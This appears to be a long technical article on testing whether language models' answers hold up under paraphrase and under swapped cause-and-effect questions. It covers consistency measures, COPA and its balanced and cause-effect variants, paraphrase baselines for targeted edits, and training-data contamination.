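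| It always gets 80% of the problems right and the rest wrong | 1.00 | 0% |

In the middle row, the share is 75%, even though the model makes all its mistakes on problems that it can solve in another wording. The other 25% comes from some problems being harder than others. The share describes variation in correctness, not the fraction of errors that a better wording would fix.

In the example of the 100 questions, 18% of the pairs disagreed in correctness, so $P_C$ is 0.82 and $E[\theta(1-\theta)]$ is 0.09. The average accuracy over both wordings is 0.79, so wording accounts for about 54% of the variation, even though accuracy dropped by only 2 points. The 54% figure assumes that the model would repeat its answers to identical questions; otherwise, it includes some randomness.

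$P_C$ is hard to compare between models of different accuracy, because it cannot fall below $1-2A(1-A)$ for a model with accuracy $A$. A value of 0.905 is the worst possible for a model with 95% accuracy but fairly good for one with 50%. $P_C$ also counts a stable wrong answer as consistent, and models can give such answers to causal questions too.

### What the human paraphrases showed

Srikanth and colleagues tested several models, all small or old by the standards of 2026. They chose the problems so that some were easy and others hard for RoBERTa-large (2019), then adjusted the results to match the ordinary mix of problems. The table gives the adjusted figures for two of the four data sets, with the share calculated from the formula above.

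| Model | Abductive: accuracy | $P_C$ | Share | Photographs: accuracy | $P_C$ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large (2019), fine-tuned | 81.5% | 0.86 | 45% | 84.6% | 0.90 | 38% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large (2021), fine-tuned | 77.3% | 0.80 | 58% | 80.5% | 0.84 | 51% |
| GPT-3 Curie (2020), prompted | 51.4% | 0.79 | 42% | 51.3% | 0.88 | 24% |

RoBERTa did best on these two sets, but wording still accounted for a large part of the variation in its correctness. GPT-3 Curie was nearly as consistent as RoBERTa on the photograph problems, but its accuracy was about chance. A simple word-counting model was perfectly consistent on the abductive problems but 52% accurate, probably because it chose the same option every time.

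The unadjusted results show how a change in accuracy can mislead. On the abductive sample, RoBERTa scored 53.6% on the original problems and 56.4% on the reworded ones, so rewording seemed to help slightly. But $P_C$ was only 0.70, which means that RoBERTa got one wording of a problem right and another wrong 30% of the time. Its accuracy probably rose because the researchers had deliberately included many originals that it got wrong, and its results on those could only improve. DeBERTa was not used to select problems, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 73.5%.

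These figures slightly overstate consistency because the calculation also compares each wording with itself. With about eight wordings per problem, correcting this would raise RoBERTa's rate of disagreement on the photograph problems from about 10% to 11%.

The study also tested whether surface patterns explained the inconsistency. The researchers trained another copy of RoBERTa on the defeasible problems but showed it only the new fact, without the conclusion that the fact was supposed to strengthen or weaken. The wording of the new fact had probably revealed the answer in the original problems this copy got right, but was unlikely to have done so in those it got wrong.

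The full model was about equally inconsistent on both groups. In the unadjusted sample, its $P_C$ was between 0.74 and 0.76 for each group in all three data sets. The adjusted figures differed between groups by up to 7 points, but neither group was consistently higher. So a changed answer does not by itself show that a model relied on a giveaway word. The test could still have missed patterns across sentences, such as words that the new fact shares with the conclusion.

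Pretraining RoBERTa on more text made it both more accurate and more consistent. Consistency rose quickly as the text grew from 1 million to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and more slowly after that. Models fine-tuned on 5% or less of the task examples gave the same answer to every problem, so they were very consistent but only about 50% accurate. With more examples, their accuracy rose and their consistency fell. A fall in consistency during training can therefore be a side effect of learning to tell problems apart.

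The researchers also compared the human rewordings with 7,295 machine-written ones, which they checked by hand. RoBERTa was more consistent on the machine-written versions in three of the four data sets. Srikanth and colleagues conclude that tests using only machine paraphrases can be misleading, because people changed the words and grammar more. But the human writers also saw the whole problem and could add details like the coupon, so some of the difference may come from small changes in content.

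### The size of the effect on ordinary questions

To interpret a model's accuracy drop on reworded causal questions, a tester needs the same model's drop on reworded ordinary questions of similar length and difficulty. If the model loses 8 points on causal questions and 7 on ordinary ones, the test reveals little about its causal understanding in particular.

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) measured the drop in accuracy on ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. It tested two models of about 7 billion parameters, and each model answered questions that the other had reworded. The answer options stayed the same.

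| Model | Question set | Original | Reworded | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2024) | ARC-Easy | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2024) | ARC-Challenge | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 (2024) | ARC-Easy | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 (2024) | ARC-Challenge | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.06 |

The drop for Qwen on ARC-Challenge is 0.07 because of rounding. Answers changed in both directions, more often from right to wrong, but the paper doesn't give the counts that a paired test needs. Without them, we can't tell how easily chance could explain a drop. Mistral's drop on ARC-Challenge amounts to about 18 fewer right answers out of 299. If 30 answers changed from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. With counts of 60 and 42, it would do so about 9% of the time.

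Two features of the procedure could also have distorted the size of the drop. The program checked only that a rewording was not empty, differed from the original and was long enough. Navarro Carranza inspected some of the rewordings and found cases where the model had added or left out information, which could have made the drop too large. When a rewording failed the checks repeatedly, the program used the original question instead, which could have made the drop too small.

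### Worst-case and best-case scoring

Some tests search for wordings that make a model fail. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to paraphrase factual questions. A paraphrase earned a reward only if it led another model to give a wrong answer and a judge model, DeepSeek-V3 (2024), classified its meaning as unchanged. Yu, Wu and colleagues aimed partly to produce training data, as did Choi in *RoParQ*, which trains models on reworded questions.

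They tested each model only on questions it had first answered correctly. One score is the share of these questions the model got wrong after a single paraphrase. The worst-case score is the share it got wrong for at least one of five paraphrases. The table gives results for the SimpleQuestions dataset, using the larger of the two paraphrasing models. The last column shows what the worst-case score would be if the five results were independent, $1-(1-e)^5$, where $e$ is the error rate after one paraphrase.

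| Model | Wrong after one | Wrong after at least one of five | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (2024) | 40.1% | 86.7% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 34.8% | 71.1% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 38.1% | 50.3% | 91% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 9.9% | 26.0% | 41% |

GPT-5's worst-case score was well below 41%, and DeepSeek-R1's was even further below its calculated figure. Their failures must therefore have clustered on particular questions, perhaps those about facts the models had learned only weakly or those for which the program wrote five similar paraphrases. GPT-5 did better on the other two sets, with worst-case scores of 17.6% on PopQA and 14.6% on TruthfulQA.

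These percentages are not comparable with an accuracy drop. In the 100-question example, the one-paraphrase score would be 10 out of 80, or 12.5%, and the eight improvements would not count. A worst-case score also rises with the number of attempts. A model that gave a random wrong answer 3% of the time would fail at least once in five attempts on 14% of questions, even if the wording never changed. A fair baseline would use five attempts at the original question.

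The paraphrases are also unusual because the program learned to write ones that cause errors. It was trained against DeepSeek-V3's judgments of meaning, so it may have learned to change the meaning in some ways that DeepSeek-V3 misses. Yu and colleagues report further analyses suggesting that changes of meaning do not explain the failures. Even so, GPT-5's 9.9% comes from these unusual paraphrases, and ordinary ones would probably cause fewer failures.

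*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau et al., 2026) uses a method called ParaEval, which gives every answer option its best wording. The method applies to multiple-choice tests in which the model doesn't write anything. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to the text of each option and counts the most probable one as its answer. An option can therefore lose just because its wording is unusual. For example, the models assigned a higher probability to "Streak test" than to "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile".

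ParaEval adds up to five rewordings of every option. If $a_i^{(j)}$ is wording $j$ of option $i$ and $q$ is the question, the option's score is

$$s_i = \max_j \log P(a_i^{(j)} \mid q)$$

and the option with the highest score is the model's answer. Wrong options get the same help as the right one. This is essential, because when the researchers reworded only the right option and kept its best version, the accuracy of their smallest English model on ARC-Easy rose by about 8 points. When they reworded only the wrong options, it fell by about 12.

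One test of ParaEval compared two models with 1 billion parameters, trained on the same information in different words. The first was trained on English text, and the second on the same text after a program had translated it into Spanish and back. On ARC-Easy, the first model scored 72.3% and the second 70.0% under standard scoring, but with ParaEval they scored 70.4% and 70.3%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a passage, the first model led by 4.4 points under standard scoring and trailed by about 1 point with ParaEval. ParaEval also shrank most of the gaps between English and Spanish models, including larger ones.

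Janeiro and colleagues go a little too far in describing such models as having identical knowledge, since two models can learn different amounts from the same information. But the shrinking gaps suggest that much of the original difference came from the wording of the options. For causal questions, a similar method could help show whether a model prefers the right cause when every cause is worded fairly. It would not show how reliably the model picks that cause in ordinary use, which is closer to what a paraphrase test measures.

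### Why a targeted edit needs a paraphrase baseline

Researchers often change one fact in a question to see whether a model responds to it. The edit also changes the wording, so some answers may change for that reason alone. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Compared to What?* with 919 patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. DeepSeek-R1 (2025) changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the patient's gender and in 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence. The difference was not statistically significant.

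The paraphrases changed answers about as often as the gender edits did, so there is little reason to think that gender mattered more than any other small edit. Without that comparison, the 14.9% rate would have looked like strong evidence of sensitivity to gender. Similar rates don't rule out an effect of gender, though, because the two edits may have changed the answers to different questions.

A baseline paraphrase must change about as much of the text as the targeted edit it is compared with. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 patient descriptions to different degrees and asked Llama-3.1-8B (2024) whether each patient could manage at home. The model changed its answer in 6% of cases when the paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it altered 60%. Comparing a light edit with a heavy paraphrase would therefore make the edit seem to have little effect, even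 if it changed the meaning. To avoid this, they used a program to write paraphrases that changed almost exactly the same share of tokens as the targeted edit.

They repeated an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice, using matched paraphrases as a control. They ran 120 comparisons using two Llama models from 2024, four kinds of edit, three medical decisions and five measures of change. Only five comparisons were significant, all involving the smaller model and an edit that added colourful language. Asking each question repeatedly was not a sufficient control. Of the 24 combinations of edit, decision and model, 14 changed the answers more than repetition did, but 12 of those 14 did not differ significantly from paraphrasing.

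The method is strict, but it can still detect large effects. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far more than after paraphrasing. Small effects are harder to detect because these tests used only 100 descriptions.

Flip rates also don't capture changes in a model's confidence that leave its answer the same, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%. In one test, Qwen3-32B (2025) classified people in short biographies as professors or nurses. Changing the person's gender raised the flip rate only 0.7 points above the paraphrase baseline, but the probability of "professor" was clearly lower when the biography described a woman. Testers with access to a model's probabilities can learn more by comparing them than by counting changed answers.

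Sensitivity tests on causal questions also need a baseline for how often answers change when only the wording does. Suppose a tester reverses cause and effect in a set of questions, for example by changing "What caused the fire?" to "What did the fire cause?", and the model changes 30% of its answers. If paraphrases that keep the meaning, with edits of similar size, change 25%, most of the apparent sensitivity to cause and effect may be sensitivity to wording.

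### Checking that the meaning stayed the same

All of these measures depend on paraphrases that preserve the meaning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that, in the comparison with gender, flawed paraphrases would raise the baseline and could hide a real effect.

A model that rewrites a question can make changes that are easy to overlook. "What was the main cause of the delay?" might become "What caused the delay?", which has more correct answers. A rewrite might also turn "may have caused" into "caused", or put more emphasis on one symptom in a patient's history. Some changes make a causal question easier. If a passage says a road flooded after a storm, and the rewrite says it flooded because of the storm, the model being tested no longer has to infer the cause.

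A program could check whether each version logically implies the other, but Srikanth and colleagues found that such checks were too strict and rejected good paraphrases. Human raters can judge each version in context, but they cost more. Many recent studies use other language models as judges. Two judges are better than one only if they make different mistakes. If each misses 20% of the faulty paraphrases, 4% get past both when their misses are independent, but 20% do when they miss the same ones.

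Li, Chen and colleagues combined several of these checks in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026). They wrote 285 questions about whether to attend first to a person or animal at little risk or to an object about to be damaged. In one, steady rain is falling on a dog in a waterproof coat and on a watercolour painting. Gemini 3.8 Flash (2026) reworded each question once. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash (both 2026), then judged separately whether each new version kept the meaning and the details, read naturally and differed enough from the original. The researchers dropped the 23 questions whose new version failed any of these checks with either judge, leaving 262.

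They also inspected 50 of the rewordings by hand and found no changes of meaning. This is reassuring, but if the 50 were a random sample, the true rate of faulty rewordings could still be as high as about 6%.

Four models answered each version four times. The table gives the share of responses that put the person or animal first and the 95% confidence interval for the change, in percentage points.

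| Model (all 2026) | Original | Reworded | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 | −6.3 to +0.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 | −4.8 to +9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 | −5.6 to +3.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 | −22.3 to +9.8 |

Every interval includes zero, so the researchers found no reliable shift. They also found none when they counted the questions on which a model put the person or animal first at least once in four responses. The intervals are wide partly because the 285 questions came from only 34 basic scenes. Questions about the same scene tend to get similar answers, so the researchers treated each scene as one unit. Data sets of causal questions built from a few templates need the same treatment, or their results will look more certain than they are.

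Li and colleagues say that the result supports robustness only to the rewordings they tested. The questions ask for a decision and have no correct answer, so the result does not measure accuracy. The table compares averages, as an accuracy drop does, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

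## COPA: asking for the cause or for the effect

To catch a model that ignores the question, a tester has to change what the question asks. COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, offers a way to do this, because each of its questions asks for either the cause or the effect of an event. Gordon, in *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, gives this example:

- **Premise:** The man broke his toe.
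- **Question:** What was the cause of this?
- **Options:** He got a hole in his sock, or he dropped a hammer on his foot.

COPA has 1,000 questions, each asking for either the cause or the effect of an event. In one that asks for an effect, somebody tips a bottle, and the model chooses between the liquid freezing and the liquid pouring out. Guessing scores 50%. The questions are split into 500 for development and 500 for testing, and researchers usually train models on the development half.

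### Words that gave the answer away

Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, checked whether the options alone gave hints about the answer. For each word, they counted the training questions in which it appeared in only one of the two options, then worked out how often that option was right. These five words applied to the most questions:

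| Word | Questions with the word in only one option | How often that option was right |
|---|---|---|
| a | 106 | 57.5% |
| the | 85 | 38.8% |
| to | 82 | 40.2% |
| was | 55 | 61.8% |
| in | 47 | 55.3% |

No single word helps much in choosing the right option. Choosing the option with the word "a" and guessing on the other questions would score less than 52% on the training set. But a model can combine many weak hints. Without the premises, a model should only be able to guess, which would score about 50%, yet RoBERTa-large (2019) scored 59.6% when trained on the options alone.

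They then called a test question "easy" if this premise-free model got it right in all three training runs, and "hard" otherwise. This gave 190 easy questions and 310 hard ones. BERT-large (2018), trained on the full questions, scored 83.9% on the easy ones and 71.9% on the hard ones. Some of this gap may exist only because the easy questions really are easier. A 2017 method that uses word statistics from a large body of text, and was not trained on COPA, also scored higher on the easy questions (75.3%) than on the hard ones (69.0%). BERT's gap was about twice as wide, which suggests that it had learned the hints.

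To remove them, five fluent English speakers wrote a mirrored version of every training question, with a new premise that made the wrong option right. In one original question, the premise is that a stain came out of a shirt, and the options are "I bleached the shirt" and "I patched the shirt". In the mirrored version, the premise is that the shirt no longer has a hole, so patching is the answer. In the combined set, Balanced COPA, each option is right once and wrong once, so the words in the options alone don't indicate which one is right. The test questions stayed the same.

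| Model | Training questions | All test questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (2018) | 500 original | 76.5% | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT-large (2018) | 500 balanced | 74.3% | 76.8% | 72.8% |
| BERT-large (2018) | 1,000 balanced | 74.5% | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa-large (2019) | 500 original | 87.7% | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa-large (2019) | 500 balanced | 86.1% | 87.4% | 85.4% |
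| RoBERTa-large (2019) | 1,000 balanced | 89.0% | 88.9% | 89.0% |

With balanced training, BERT lost its advantage on the easy questions but kept most of its overall score, so it had been using the hints without depending on them entirely. Its gain on the hard questions was small compared with the variation between training runs. RoBERTa's gain on them appeared only with 1,000 training questions, so the extra data could explain it as well as the balancing does.

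Kavumba and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa does not appear to rely on superficial cues. I think their own figures suggest some reliance, because RoBERTa had a statistically significant gap of 6.3 points between easy and hard questions, and the gap vanished after training on all the balanced questions.

### Hiding the question

A mirrored item changes the premise but keeps the question. A model can therefore answer it correctly by choosing whichever option fits the premise, regardless of whether the question asks for a cause or an effect. A 2021 follow-up study found that a program could score 66.8% on COPA by choosing the option closer in meaning to the premise. In the same study, BERT-large fine-tuned on COPA scored 69.5%.

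The researchers tested this suspicion by masking the question type. The input to their models indicated the type by sentence order, with the cause first, rather than by the word "cause" or "effect". The option therefore came before the premise in questions about a cause and after it in questions about an effect. To mask the type, they chose the order at random, so about half the questions kept their order and the others became the opposite question.

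If the sentences are in random order, a model can't use the order to work out whether it should give the cause or the effect. If the model still does just as well, its success must come from the content of the sentences.

The size of the fall shows how much the order mattered. Let $A$ be a model's ordinary accuracy and $M$ its accuracy with masking. The half that kept its order should still score about $A$, so accuracy on the swapped half is roughly

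$$S = 2M - A$$

where a "right" answer is still the answer to the original question. If a model ignores the order, $S = A$. If it follows the order and guesses when neither option answers the swapped question, $S$ is 50%. The last column below applies this formula to the study's results.

| Model | Training | Ordinary ($A$) | Masked ($M$) | Swapped half ($S$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal word statistics (2017) | None on COPA | 70.8% | 61.1% | 51% |
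| BERT-large (2018) | Original | 69.5% | 69.0% | 69% |
| BERT-large (2018) | Balanced | 70.0% | 69.6% | 69% |
| RoBERTa-large (2019) | Original | 86.3% | 82.8% | 79% |
| RoBERTa-large (2019) | Balanced | 87.3% | 83.5% | 80% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge (2019) | Original | 88.0% | 80.2% | 72% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge (2019) | Balanced | 87.9% | 84.1% | 80% |
| DeBERTa-large (2020) | Original | 91.6% | 87.8% | 84% |
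| DeBERTa-large (2020) | Balanced | 91.8% | 88.8% | 86% |

BERT made almost no use of the order. The other three language models used it somewhat, ALBERT most of all, but they usually chose the same option when the question was reversed.

High masked scores reflect COPA as much as the models, so they do not prove that the models could not tell a cause from an effect. Told only that a man broke his toe, a person would also choose the hammer over the sock. Most people asked for the *result* of the broken toe would probably still choose the hammer as the less silly option. *SemEval-2012 Task 7* (Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele, 2012) describes the task as picking the sentence that more plausibly has a causal relation to the premise. That description doesn't mention direction, so a model that ignores the question type can follow it quite well.

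### A cause and an effect as the two options

BCOPA-CE, from the same study, prevents this shortcut. For each of the 500 premises in COPA's test set, English speakers wrote the missing cause or effect. Each premise then had one cause and one effect, and the researchers asked for each separately, making 1,000 questions. For the premise "The accident was my fault", the cause is "I was absent-minded" and the effect is "I felt guilty". The task is easy for people, whose majority answers were right at least 99% of the time.

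A model that ignores the question chooses the same option both times. It gets exactly one of the two questions right, so it scores 50% however accurately it identifies related events.

The study also ran a distractor test on ordinary COPA questions to see how strongly similarity to the premise influenced the models' choices. It added a third option that repeated the premise. For example, a question asking why the man broke his toe would include the option "The man broke his toe", which matches the premise exactly but can't be its cause. Since three options are harder than two, a control version added a random wrong option instead.

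| Model | Training | Random third option | Premise as third option | BCOPA-CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (2018) | Original | 59.3% | 11.6% | 51.5% |
| BERT-large (2018) | Balanced | 63.3% | 13.0% | 51.1% |
| RoBERTa-large (2019) | Original | 83.3% | 66.7% | 73.0% |
| RoBERTa-large (2019) | Balanced | 85.6% | 65.7% | 69.2% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge (2019) | Original | 86.7% | 71.9% | 80.5% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge (2019) | Balanced | 86.4% | 61.2% | 71.4% |
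| DeBERTa-large (2020) | Original | 90.8% | 77.9% | 72.3% |
| DeBERTa-large (2020) | Balanced | 91.1% | 78.9% | 69.8% |

BERT chose the repeated premise nearly every time, and on BCOPA-CE it scored barely above a model that ignores the question. More surprisingly, DeBERTa had the best score on ordinary COPA, but ALBERT beat it by 8 points on BCOPA-CE, where the answer depends on the question. A model that chooses the same option for both questions about a premise gets one of them wrong, so a model that scores $a$ on BCOPA-CE did this for at most $2(1-a)$ of the premises. This limit is 55% for DeBERTa and 39% for ALBERT.

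Training on the mirrored items increased the models' reliance on similarity in most of these comparisons. The extra drop in score from repeating the premise, compared with adding a random option, grew from 14.7 to 25.2 points for ALBERT and by about 3 points each for BERT and RoBERTa. It shrank only for DeBERTa, by less than a point. On BCOPA-CE, all four models scored lower after this training, though BERT's score was already so low that it could barely fall.

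The researchers suggest that seeing each pair of options twice led the models to rely on similarity of meaning. In the shirt example, "hole" in the new premise is related to "patched", and "stain" in the old one to "bleached", while the question is the same both times. A model could therefore get both items right just by matching the topic. But balanced training raised all four models' scores on the hard COPA questions, BERT's from 61.6% to 69.7%. So it did weaken the word hints it was meant to remove, while strengthening a different surface pattern.

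The distractor results should be read with some caution because the models' training data never paired a sentence with itself. The distractor also repeats every word of the premise, so the test can't separate the effect of similar wording from that of a similar topic. BCOPA-CE avoids both problems.

The models could learn to use the question when training required it. The researchers added a penalty for preferring either option when the cause and effect were swapped. BCOPA-CE scores then rose to 64.1% for BERT, 83.9% for RoBERTa, 86.7% for ALBERT and 86.3% for DeBERTa, and scores on ordinary COPA also rose slightly.

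### Combining the two tests

Swapping cause and effect in the question is a sensitivity test, which exposes a model that chooses answers by topic. But a model could pass by reacting only to the word "cause", so the tester should also reword the question, for example from "What was the cause of this?" to "What brought this about?"

| | Answer stays the same after rewording | Answer changes after rewording |
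|---|---|---|
| **Answer changes correctly after the swap** | The model probably uses what the question asks. | The model may depend on a keyword such as "cause" and miss the same request in other words. |
| **Answer stays the same after the swap** | The model probably ignores the question and chooses by topic, by habit or from memory. | The model reacts to wording but not to the difference between cause and effect. |

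RoBERTa's handling of active and passive questions, in the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, belongs in the bottom right.

Even a result in the top left cell could have a simpler explanation. Causes come before effects, so a model that had learned only the usual order of events could pass BCOPA-CE by choosing the earlier event for "cause" and the later one for "effect". Adding an option that describes an earlier event with no causal link, such as "I had breakfast" before the accident, would help to rule this out.

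The tester should score the questions about each premise together. A model that guesses and a model that ignores the question both score 50% on BCOPA-CE, but the guesser gets both questions right for a quarter of the premises, while the other model never does. If each question also comes in a second wording, the guesser gets all four right for only about 6% of premises. A model that answers all four correctly for most premises has passed both the cause-effect test and the paraphrase test on the same premises, which separate averages can't show.

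### Newer models

All of these experiments used small models released between 2017 and 2020, after training on a few hundred questions. Later models answer COPA questions without such training, and the best make almost no errors. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.2% for Llama 2 7B (2023), 93.7% for Llama 3 8B (2024), 94.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) and 99.1% for Claude 3 Opus (2024). A search found no COPA or BCOPA-CE scores for models released in 2025 or 2026, though some may exist. Since DeBERTa could reach 87.8% with the question hidden, even Claude's 99.1% doesn't establish whether it used the question.

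Chi and colleagues also wrote new causal questions from news articles published in early 2024, after the four models' training data ended. Scores fell to between 61.6% and 75.8% on the easier version and between 56.5% and 69.2% on the harder one. They interpret the drop as a sign that the models mostly retrieve causal knowledge from training. Part of the drop may instead come from ambiguous questions or a faulty answer key, since GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote both the questions and the key yet scored only 73.2% on the easier version.

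Testers now usually state the question type in words. *BHASA* (2023), a test suite for Southeast Asian languages, prompts models to pick the choice that is most likely to be the "cause" or "effect" of a situation. With a chatbot, a tester would mask the question type by deleting that word and swap it by replacing the word with the other. Results from models that received the question type only through the order of the sentences may not carry over to chatbots.

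Two studies from 2024 come close to this comparison:

- *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 (2022) and Llama 2 7B (2023) were more accurate on COPA's effect questions than on its cause questions. It suggests that an event has more possible causes than effects. But the two kinds of question have different premises and options, so the effect questions may just be easier. BCOPA-CE would avoid this by asking both about the same premise.
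- *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right* (2024) asked models, including some from the GPT family, whether one part of a sentence caused the other, and then the reverse. Some of its prompts biased every model towards "yes", whatever the sentence. The study concludes that the models had some grasp of causal direction but that it was "far from perfect".

COPA-style items are still in use. *PoETa v2* (2025), a test suite for Portuguese, includes Balanced COPA, and its example item asks whether rain or sunshine caused the ground to be wet. Sunshine is neither a cause nor an effect of wet ground, so a model could answer without reading the question. Another task in the suite gives two sentences, such as one about a loud noise and one about a boy looking up from his book, and asks which caused the other. A model can't use topic to choose between them, because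 both sentences describe the same scene.

### Leaked questions

COPA's questions have been public for more than a decade. Gordon offers the whole package for download, including the test set, and asks competitors to behave ethically. The questions can end up in a model's training data even if nobody cheats, because developers collect text from the web automatically.

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched four large collections of training text for the test questions of 82 data sets, counting a question as present if one document contained all of its parts. It found every COPA test question in RedPajama, an open collection. The method gives an upper limit on exact copies, because a document can contain all the parts of a question without containing the question itself. It searched only for the questions, not their answers. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) treats text that contains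 both as a separate problem from text that contains only the question, because a model that has read both can retrieve the answer, while reading the question alone gives less direct help.

Leaked questions don't always raise scores measurably. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) compared each model's accuracy on a whole test with its accuracy on the questions that did not overlap with its training text, using four Llama 1 models and three Pythia models, all from 2023. Its methods flagged up to about half of COPA as overlapping, but it found no significant benefit for any model.

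This result is only weakly reassuring because COPA is small. If a model scored 85% and 250 questions were free of overlap, the standard error would be about 2.3 points, so a gain of 3 or 4 points could easily go undetected. Singh and colleagues note a slight upward trend for COPA that they could not distinguish from chance. On several other tests, larger models gained more from overlap than smaller ones, so the result may not hold for today's much larger models.

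Swapped questions can also help detect memorised answers. A model that had memorised "I felt guilty" as the answer to "The accident was my fault" would tend to repeat it when asked for the cause, and get that question wrong. This works only while the swapped version is new to the model. BCOPA-CE dates from 2021, so a tester checking a model from 2026 should write new causes and effects.

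## Event pairs: changing the voice, the connective and the sentence

COPA-style tests change which event a question asks for. A tester can instead keep the same two events and change how the sentence connects them. "Does excessive rainfall cause flooding?" and "Is flooding caused by excessive rainfall?" mean nearly the same thing, but only the first question puts the cause before the effect. Causes more often come first in written text, so a model might learn to treat the first event as the cause.

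### Active and passive questions

In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025) looked for this habit in nine models released between 2023 and 2025: GPT-4o, o1, o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 Nemotron, Mistral Nemo, Mixtral and Phi-4-mini. They started with 276 cause-effect pairs that argumentation experts had taken from climate discussions on Reddit and X. Each model filled in the steps between cause and effect, such as "excessive rainfall" between "climate change" and "flooding". The researchers then split the chains into more than 80,000 neighbouring pairs and asked the models four yes/no questions about each pair.

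The table shows the four questions for one pair. The last column gives the output of a model that answers yes whenever the real cause comes first.

| Question | Named first | Expected answer | Answer from order alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does excessive rainfall cause flooding? | Cause | Yes | Yes |
| Is flooding caused by excessive rainfall? | Effect | Yes | No |
| Does flooding cause excessive rainfall? | Effect | No | No |
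| Is excessive rainfall caused by flooding? | Cause | No | Yes |

Disagreement between the active and passive answers ranged from 0.09 to 0.24 for the correct direction and from 0.25 to 0.51 for the reversed direction. The models accepted about half of the reversed pairs as causal. Allein and colleagues conclude that the models are susceptible to "position heuristics", meaning that they judge causes partly by the order in which a question names the events.

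Order alone can't explain why the reversed pairs did worse, because a model that followed only the order would change its answer on every pair in both directions. A better explanation combines order with what the model already associates. Suppose a model answers yes when

$$s + c > 0$$

where $s$ is how strongly it associates the two events in the direction asked about, and $c$ is a small push from the wording, say $+1$ or $-1$. If $s = 5$, the answer is yes in both voices. If $s = 0.5$, the answer changes with the voice. The correct pairs probably had high values of $s$, since the models had proposed those links themselves. Many reversed pairs probably had values near zero, where a small push is enough.

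But $c$ could come from something other than order, such as the passive being less common. It could also be random variation, because the researchers ran each question only once. The direction of the changes would help separate these explanations. If order matters, models should accept a reversed pair more often in the passive than in the active, because the passive puts the real cause first. The published figures combine changes in both directions, so they don't show whether this happened.

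Part of the gap also comes from how often the answer is yes. If a model answers yes to 90% of questions in each voice, and the two sets of answers are otherwise unrelated, the answers will differ on 18% of pairs. If it answers yes to 50%, they will differ on 50%. A flip rate of 12% in the first case would be about as good as 33% in the second, since each is about a third below the rate expected by chance.

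One of the study's two measures widens the gap further. The Hamming distance is simply the flip rate, but the Jaccard dissimilarity leaves out pairs that got "no" in both voices:

$$J = \frac{\text{pairs with different answers}}{\text{pairs with at least one "yes"}}$$

Suppose a model changes its answer on 12 of 100 pairs. If it answers yes both times on 84 pairs, $J$ is 12/96, or about 0.13. If it answers yes both times on only 44, $J$ is 12/56, or about 0.21, although the same number of answers changed.

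Accepting a reversed pair isn't always a mistake. Allein and colleagues point out that pollution harms trees, but losing trees can also lead to soil erosion and water pollution. Melting ice and warming likewise reinforce each other. Such two-way effects justify some of the yes answers, but they don't explain why a model would change its answer between the active and passive versions of a question. A careful reader might still hesitate over some passives, because "Is flooding caused by excessive rainfall?" can sound like a question about floods in general, and burst dams cause floods too.

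The study has no human results for the four questions, but ten students judged 36 of the chains written by o1 (2024), with four students judging each chain. A majority found every link causal in 27 of the 36, though the students barely agreed beyond chance (Fleiss's kappa of 0.08). The models' verdicts differed from the students' on half of these chains. A chain passed the models' check only if every link got a yes in the correct direction and a no in reverse, so unstable answers to reversed questions could make a chain fail even if people found it sensible.

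The experiment supports the claim that wording affects causal judgments, especially weakly held ones. It doesn't show that the models had memorised particular wordings, because nobody compared the questions with the models' training text.

### Training on one order and testing on the other

A more direct test controls what the model reads in training. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) fine-tuned models on generated statements about which of two events came first. Some training sets always mentioned the earlier event first, and others always mentioned it second. The models inferred a causal relation only when the test question mentioned the events in the same order as the training statements. Because the researchers chose the order in the training data, this is stronger evidence of reliance on order of mention than the climate results. The models were also wrong to infer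 causation from these statements, since one event preceding another doesn't establish that it caused the other.

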